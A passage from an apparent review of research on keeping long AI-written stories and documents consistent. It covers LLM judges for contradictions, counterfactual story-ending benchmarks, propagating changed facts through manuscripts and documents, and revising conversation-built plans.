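| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
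|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no real difference at 10,000 words, but its advantage grew as stories got longer. It cost about the same as the summary, roughly $1.30 for a 100,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Access to the exact earlier wording mattered at least as much as the record. In a test with DeepSeek at 20,000 words, removing the record raised the error rate from 8.4 to 9.4, while removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8.

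Measuring contradictions in stories this long required a different procedure. When the judge read whole stories by an earlier version of the system, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The longer stories looked more consistent because they had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions in five times as many words. Wan and Chen think the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

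They therefore put a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge reads the entire story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. This keeps the amount of text to check about the same at every length. In a separate test with planted contradictions, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found explicit ones just as reliably after 100,000 words of earlier text. So a recent model can apparently find a contradiction across a whole novel, even if it can't list them all. The procedure measures only the end of each long story, so the middle could be better or worse.

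### How far to trust the judges

Li, Guo and colleagues tested their own judge on 200 stories in which a language model had planted 1,000 errors. The judge found 550 of them, and 88 percent of its reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists found an average of 139 errors each, and 66 percent of their reports were right.

The novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which left little time to compare details across a story, so the comparison does not show that the judge finds more errors than a careful person could. The judge also missed 45 percent of the planted errors. If it misses natural errors at a similar rate, the true error rates on ConStory-Bench are nearly twice the published ones.

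The auditor in NCP-Bench seems to give few false alarms. Human experts reviewed the final results of 100 runs with GPT-4o-mini as narrator and disputed four of the factual conflicts. All four were borderline cases in which a fact, or a character's knowledge of it, might have legitimately changed. But nearly all these runs had ended in a reported conflict, so the review mainly tested for false alarms and hardly tested whether the auditor had missed earlier conflicts.

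Changing the auditor made a moderate difference. Ma and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini experiment with three auditors, which reported factual conflicts in 60, 64 and 67 percent of runs. The auditors differed more on broken commitments, which they reported in 26, 32 and 41 percent of runs.

The instructions given to a judge can matter far more. Wan and Chen told their judge to report only errors after a marker in the text. They used the same instructions on 20 stories, first with no marker and then with every chapter marked for checking. The second run produced nearly three times as many reports, and when the researchers checked them by hand, about the same share were correct. The share of confirmed underlying errors that the judge found rose from 38 to 91 percent, counting only errors found in at least one of the two runs.

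Error rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when they use the same benchmark and nominally the same measure.

| Study | Writer | Judge | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues | GPT-5, with reasoning | o4-mini | 0.11 |
| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* | GPT-5 with NarraWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.19 |
| Wan and Chen | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole story at once | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every chapter marked | 5.43 |

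The table shows almost fifty times as many errors for GPT-5.6 Luna as for the older GPT-5, but the difference is much more likely to come from the third judge checking more thoroughly than from Luna making that many more errors. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same judge checks every system, but they can still favor a system whose mistakes that judge tends to miss.

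## Carrying a changed fact through an existing story or document

FlawedFictions creates contradictions by rewriting part of a story and leaving the rest unchanged. Ordinary revision can produce the same kind of contradiction by accident. If someone changes Messi's club in the first chapter of a biography, a later chapter may still describe him as captain of Inter Miami.

Carrying a changed fact through a text resembles handling the ripple effects of an edit to a model's weights. But a person or program can check every sentence in a text, while no one can list all the facts stored in a model. Unedited sentences also stay exactly as they were, whereas a weight edit can disturb unrelated facts. The hard part is recognizing which sentences depend on the changed fact, since many never mention it.

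### Rewriting the end of a story

The standard test for stories is TimeTravel, which Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. Each case has five parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise | Ana has just had a baby girl. |
| Initial event | She wants her daughter to have pierced ears. |
| Original ending | She takes the baby to a studio to have her ears pierced, puts in tiny diamond studs and loves the earrings. |
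| Counterfactual event | Ana dislikes the idea of pierced ears. |
| Edited ending | She skips the studio, puts tiny diamond stickers on the baby's ears and loves the fake earrings. |

The task is to write the fifth part from the other four. To build the collection, crowdworkers changed the second sentence of existing five-sentence stories, and other workers rewrote the last three sentences with as few changes as possible. This produced 29,849 rewritten endings.

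The requirement to make few changes resembles the principle of minimal change in belief revision. Without it, a model could write any ending that suits the new event, and nobody could tell whether it had identified which parts of the old ending depended on the old event. But the requirement also rewards copying, as one of the 2019 examples shows. In the original story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer match, apologizes and plays the best game of his life. In the changed version, he is learning the guitar instead. A GPT-2 model trained on human rewrites wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologized and played the best song of his life. Without that training, the model wrote that he went on tour with a band, which makes sense but keeps nothing of the original ending.

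*Back to the Future* (2020) describes the early models as recognizing the new event but straying far from the original story. This is a little unfair as a description of several model versions, because Qin and colleagues gave them only the premise and the new event, without the original ending.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories*, tried to find the words that need to change. For each word *w* in the ending, they compared how likely a language model finds it after the old event and after the new one:

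$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{premise, old event, earlier words})}{P(w \mid \text{premise, new event, earlier words})}$$

In one story, Kelly plays a Mario game, beats the last level and is happy. The new event is that she never beats the game. If "happy" has a probability of 0.06 after the old event and 0.01 after the new one, the ratio is 6, so the word probably conflicts with the new event. Words about playing through the levels should have ratios near 1 and stay. The system then tries replacing, deleting or inserting single words, mostly where the ratio is high, and accepts or rejects each change based on how fluent the edited ending is and how well it fits the new event.

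#### A happy ending after a plane crash

Newer models still tend to copy too much or rewrite too much. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on TimeTravel's human rewrites. In one test case, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and the new event is that her plane crashes into the ocean, killing everyone on board. The fine-tuned model repeated the original ending, in which the travelers shop and see historical sites, and Kimmy is very excited.

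They also trained the model by reinforcement learning. The reward was based on how many stages of a typical plot another model judged each ending to contain. The table compares the results. Gemini 3 Flash rated each ending from 1 to 3 on whether it was logical, had connected events and was as complete as the original. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an ending shares with the human rewrites.

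| Ending written by | Logical | Lowest of the three ratings | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.88 | 2.81 | not applicable |
| Llama, no extra training | 2.74 | 2.08 | 0.34 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on human rewrites | 2.32 | 2.26 | 0.81 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 2.79 | 2.55 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning made the endings less logical but much more similar to the human ones. Human rewriters keep most of the original wording, so a model that copies the original scores well on BLEU even if its ending doesn't reflect the crash.

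Reinforcement learning improved consistency largely by making the model's edits larger. In Kimmy's case, the model wrote that searchers found the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean. The human rewriter kept much more of the original, writing that Kimmy had just wanted to see the museums and churches and that her parents spent a lot of time planning her funeral. None of the three ratings penalizes unnecessary rewriting. They are also noisy, since Gemini's correlation with the human raters on logic was only 0.34, although the humans agreed with one another even less.

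Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, address the problem of copying with a score that subtracts similarity to the old ending:

$$\Delta = M(\hat{y}, y') - M(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's ending, *y*′ the human rewrite, *y* the original ending and *M* any measure of similarity. The researchers trained a small model with 0.4 billion parameters to do well on scores of this kind. On ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, the version closest to the human rewrites scored 61.5 against them, and its published Δ implies a score of 76.9 against the original endings. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 46.9 against the rewrites and 54.9 against the originals when it had no example to follow. Every model tested was closer to the original than to the rewrite on this measure.

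Word overlap is still an unreliable test of meaning after subtracting similarity to the original. In one story, Julie scores the winning goal, and the new event makes her a spectator in the stands. With one retrieved example in its prompt, GPT-4o still had Ashley pass Julie the ball, then ended the game in a tie. That ending scored 66.7 on ROUGE-L, while the small model's ending, which correctly had Julie cheering from the stands, scored 62.7. The small model's lead over GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that it is better at working out consequences.

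### From 215 documents to 80

In a scientific paper, many descriptions can depend on a single number. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models revise these descriptions when the number changes. In one case, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so the paper can no longer call it "medium-scale" or refer to "a few hundred items".

Kruthof generated artificial manuscripts from a graph of facts in order to know exactly which sentences depend on which facts. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the sentences in more natural prose. The main test has 122 edits to 89 manuscripts, and each edit requires changes to about 16 other sentences on average. These sentences fall into four types.

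| How the sentence depends on the number | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| States it | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
| Uses the standard label | "medium-scale" | 226 |
| Uses a paraphrase from a fixed list | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
| Uses a free paraphrase | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 |

The benchmark separately scores direct changes, dependent changes and damage to unrelated sentences. Its main measure, *edit-ripple adherence*, is the share of dependent sentences that the model revises correctly. A program first checks that the sentence contains the new value or a known equivalent and no longer contains the old value. If the sentence fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges it three times, because a good revision may use words that the program doesn't recognize.

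Find-and-replace can handle the first two types, so the most informative cases are the paraphrases and a few sentences that the model should delete. On these 461 hard cases, the best of five systems, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 70.5 percent of the time and the worst 14.8 percent. Opus corrected every sentence that stated the number and all but one that used the standard label. On a separate version of the test that mixes easy and hard sentences, find-and-replace scored 75 percent, so a system can score well overall without handling most of the hard cases.

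An edit has almost four hard cases on average. If errors were independent, Opus would get all of them right for only about a quarter of the edits, so an author relying on it would usually still have to look for leftover claims.

Opus's score of 70.5 percent depends heavily on the judge. The program accepted only 30 of Opus's 461 hard cases, and the judge accepted another 295. An outside rater agreed closely with the judge about whether revised sentences stated the new fact (κ = 0.87 on 30 hard cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Replacing the judge with a Llama model did not change the ranking of the rescored systems. The scorer is a little too strict because it gave no credit for 17 sentences that Opus had rightly deleted. Counting them would raise Opus's score to about 74 percent.

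It is less clear that every labeled sentence had to change. One edit raises the number of models tested from four to seven, and the benchmark counts leaving the phrase "restricted coverage of the model space" unchanged as an error. Many researchers would still describe seven models that way. The label depends on the generator's cutoff for "restricted", a choice similar to picking the deduction anchor for an edited fact. When Kruthof and the outside rater judged whether sentences *should* have changed, their agreement was slightly worse than chance (κ = −0.04). This may be partly because nearly every answer in the sample was yes, which makes κ unreliable.

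#### Planning made the best model worse

Asking Opus to write a short plan before revising the manuscript lowered its score on the hard cases from 70.5 to 55.5 percent. With a plan, Opus missed 106 paraphrased sentences that it had corrected without one, and corrected only 34 that it had missed. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but the losses outnumber the gains by three to one. GPT-5-mini also lost some of its successes on paraphrased sentences when it planned first, but none on the easy ones.

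Kruthof suggests that the plan may leave out sentences, make the model too cautious about changing anything not listed, or take up room in the prompt. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The first would be easy to test by comparing each plan with the list of dependent sentences.

Real papers contain similar dependencies. A GPT-5-mini classifier classified 74 of 199 language-research papers from April 2026 (37 percent) as containing descriptions that depend on a number. This figure shows how often the problem could arise, but it doesn't measure how well models would revise those papers.

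### Keeping a record of what depends on what

Instead of leaving a model to find the dependent sentences each time, a system can record the dependencies in advance. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, do this for long documents. They turn each section, paragraph, table and figure into a point in a graph, with four kinds of link:

- *References* connect a passage to something it names, such as "Figure 3".
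- *Depends* links connect a passage to another that it needs in order to make sense. A language model identifies them by judging whether the passage would become incomplete or ambiguous without the other one.
- *Contains* links connect a section to its parts.
- *Related* links connect passages with similar meanings.

Suppose a guide to Inter Miami lists Messi as captain in Table 1. A paragraph in a later chapter cites the table, and the paragraph just below it discusses the captain's leadership without naming him. A user asks the system to update Table 1 because Messi has moved to Milan. The update would go as follows:

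1. The system finds the target. Here the request names Table 1. Otherwise, the system would look for the passages closest in meaning to the request.
2. It follows the table's links in both directions and collects both paragraphs.
3. It ranks what it has found, with references first, then dependencies, containing sections and related passages.
4. It puts as much of this as fits into a limit of about 1,500 tokens, and the model makes the edit.
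5. It checks that every reference still leads somewhere, that key terms still match in dependent passages and that related passages have not drifted apart. Messi's name has gone from the table, so the system flags the dependent paragraphs for review.
6. It recomputes the links of every passage that changed.

The search in step 2 goes only one link from the target. If a passage depends on the leadership paragraph but not directly on the table, the search would reach it only after that paragraph changes. The system also looks for unstated dependencies mainly among five to ten nearby passages, so it could miss a remark about the captain fifty pages later.

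On 1,900 test edits with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the share of edits that kept the document consistent rose from 56 to 76 percent. Without the dependency links it was 62 percent, and without the final checks it was 71 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 80 percent with the graph and little reasoning, compared with 58 percent with the whole document and a lot of reasoning.

The comparison favors the graph, however. The baseline received the whole document but changed only the targeted section, so it could not repair anything elsewhere. It also used only about 1,800 tokens per edit on average, so most of the documents must have been short. The consistency checks are fixed rules about references, key terms and section numbers, so they would not detect that "neither tiny nor sprawling" no longer describes a dataset. Even by these rules, LEDGER reached only 54 percent when the edit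 moved or renumbered whole sections.

#### Records for stories

Wang and colleagues warn that their method may work less well on creative writing, which has few numbered figures or cross-references. Story systems therefore record characters, objects and events instead.

*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier et al., 2026) extracts such records from each finished chapter. Each record includes its source chapter and passage, and the range of chapters for which it holds. If a key is in a drawer from chapter 3 and someone moves it in chapter 7, the record placing it in the drawer holds only until chapter 7. When the writer changes and republishes chapter 3, the system extracts that chapter's records again and invalidates later records that depended on the old version.

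This corrects the memory but not the prose. If chapter 7 still has someone take the key from the drawer, the writer or another model has to fix that sentence. The experiments tested only whether the records help answer questions about a story. On 176 questions that needed evidence from at least two chapters, the system answered 90 percent correctly, compared with 57 percent for Graphiti, a general memory system that also tracks when facts hold. The tests included no revised chapters, and Saifullah and colleagues leave the effect on written chapters to future work.

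Wan and Chen's NstAgent can correct earlier chapters directly, but it finalizes the outline before writing the first chapter. This makes it better suited to correcting small errors than to making changes that alter the plot.

*StoryState* (Sarkar, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates facts about the whole story from facts about single pages in illustrated children's books. Moving a television on page 3 changes only that page's record, while giving Lily green eyes changes the shared character sheet and every page that shows her. An edit changed 1.6 of a book's ten pages on average, compared with 4.5 for an earlier method and 4.4 for *StoryState* without the record. The researchers count fewer changed pages as better, which measures needless changes well, but a system that failed to update half the pictures of Lily would also get a good score.

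### Revising plans made in conversation

Some dependencies don't appear in the finished text. A user planning a trip with a chatbot might say early on that the hotel must be near the conference, but the final itinerary may list only the two addresses. If the conference moves, the model needs the earlier conversation to identify that the hotel booking should change too.

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 itineraries, invoices, project schedules and similar records that a model had built up over a conversation. Each record has about 10, 50 or 100 entries. The user asks for one local change, and the model has to list every necessary change. People checked and corrected the expected answers. The main score is the share of cases in which the revised record is entirely right, so one missed entry fails the whole case.

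The six models tested, all fairly small or inexpensive, got between 68 and 93 percent of cases right in one attempt when given both the record and the conversation. Without the conversation, the largest Qwen3.5 model fell from 90 to 82 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini, which did best, fell only from 93 to 91.

Kikuta then tried several ways of using more computation for each answer. The table shows how each changed the score, in percent, when the model ran five times per request.

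| Method | Change in score, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Make four attempts, then have the model choose one | +3.3 to +12.5 |
| Make five attempts and keep the one most like the others | +1.8 to +7.7 |
| Make one attempt, then review and revise it four times | +0.5 to +8.2 |
| Make five attempts and keep only the changes they all share | −21.3 to −13.2 |

For the GPT models, cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so five runs cost about five times as much as one. Having a Qwen model choose among its attempts cost 5.7 to 7.5 times as much, because it wrote long reasoning before choosing. Most of the benefit came within four or five runs. Kikuta found that choosing one of three attempts gave the best return, with a gain of 2.2 to 9.7 percent. He recommends using a fourth run to make the choice, or keeping the most typical of the three attempts when speed matters more.

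### Missed changes and needless ones

Most of the errors in Kikuta's study were missed changes. When Opus failed on EditPropBench's hard cases, it also usually left the outdated sentence word for word as it was. Edited models fail differently. Most of their wrong answers on RippleEdits no longer gave the old fact but didn't give the correct new one either, and weight edits also made models get wrong many facts that should have stayed the same.

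The way the model makes the change probably explains much of this. A model that lists changes to a record leaves everything else alone by default, so it damages an unrelated entry only if it wrongly lists a change to it. When it writes a new ending to a story, it produces every sentence again, and needless changes become much more common.

Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. When Kikuta accepted every change that appeared in at least one attempt, the models made many needless changes. When he required all attempts to agree, almost every remaining error was a missed change.

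Missed changes in a text are easier to repair than damage to a model's weights, because the outdated sentence can be found and corrected without affecting the others. But models are not very good at finding their own omissions. Reviewing an answer four times only somewhat reduced the number of missed changes, and making several new attempts and choosing among them usually worked better.
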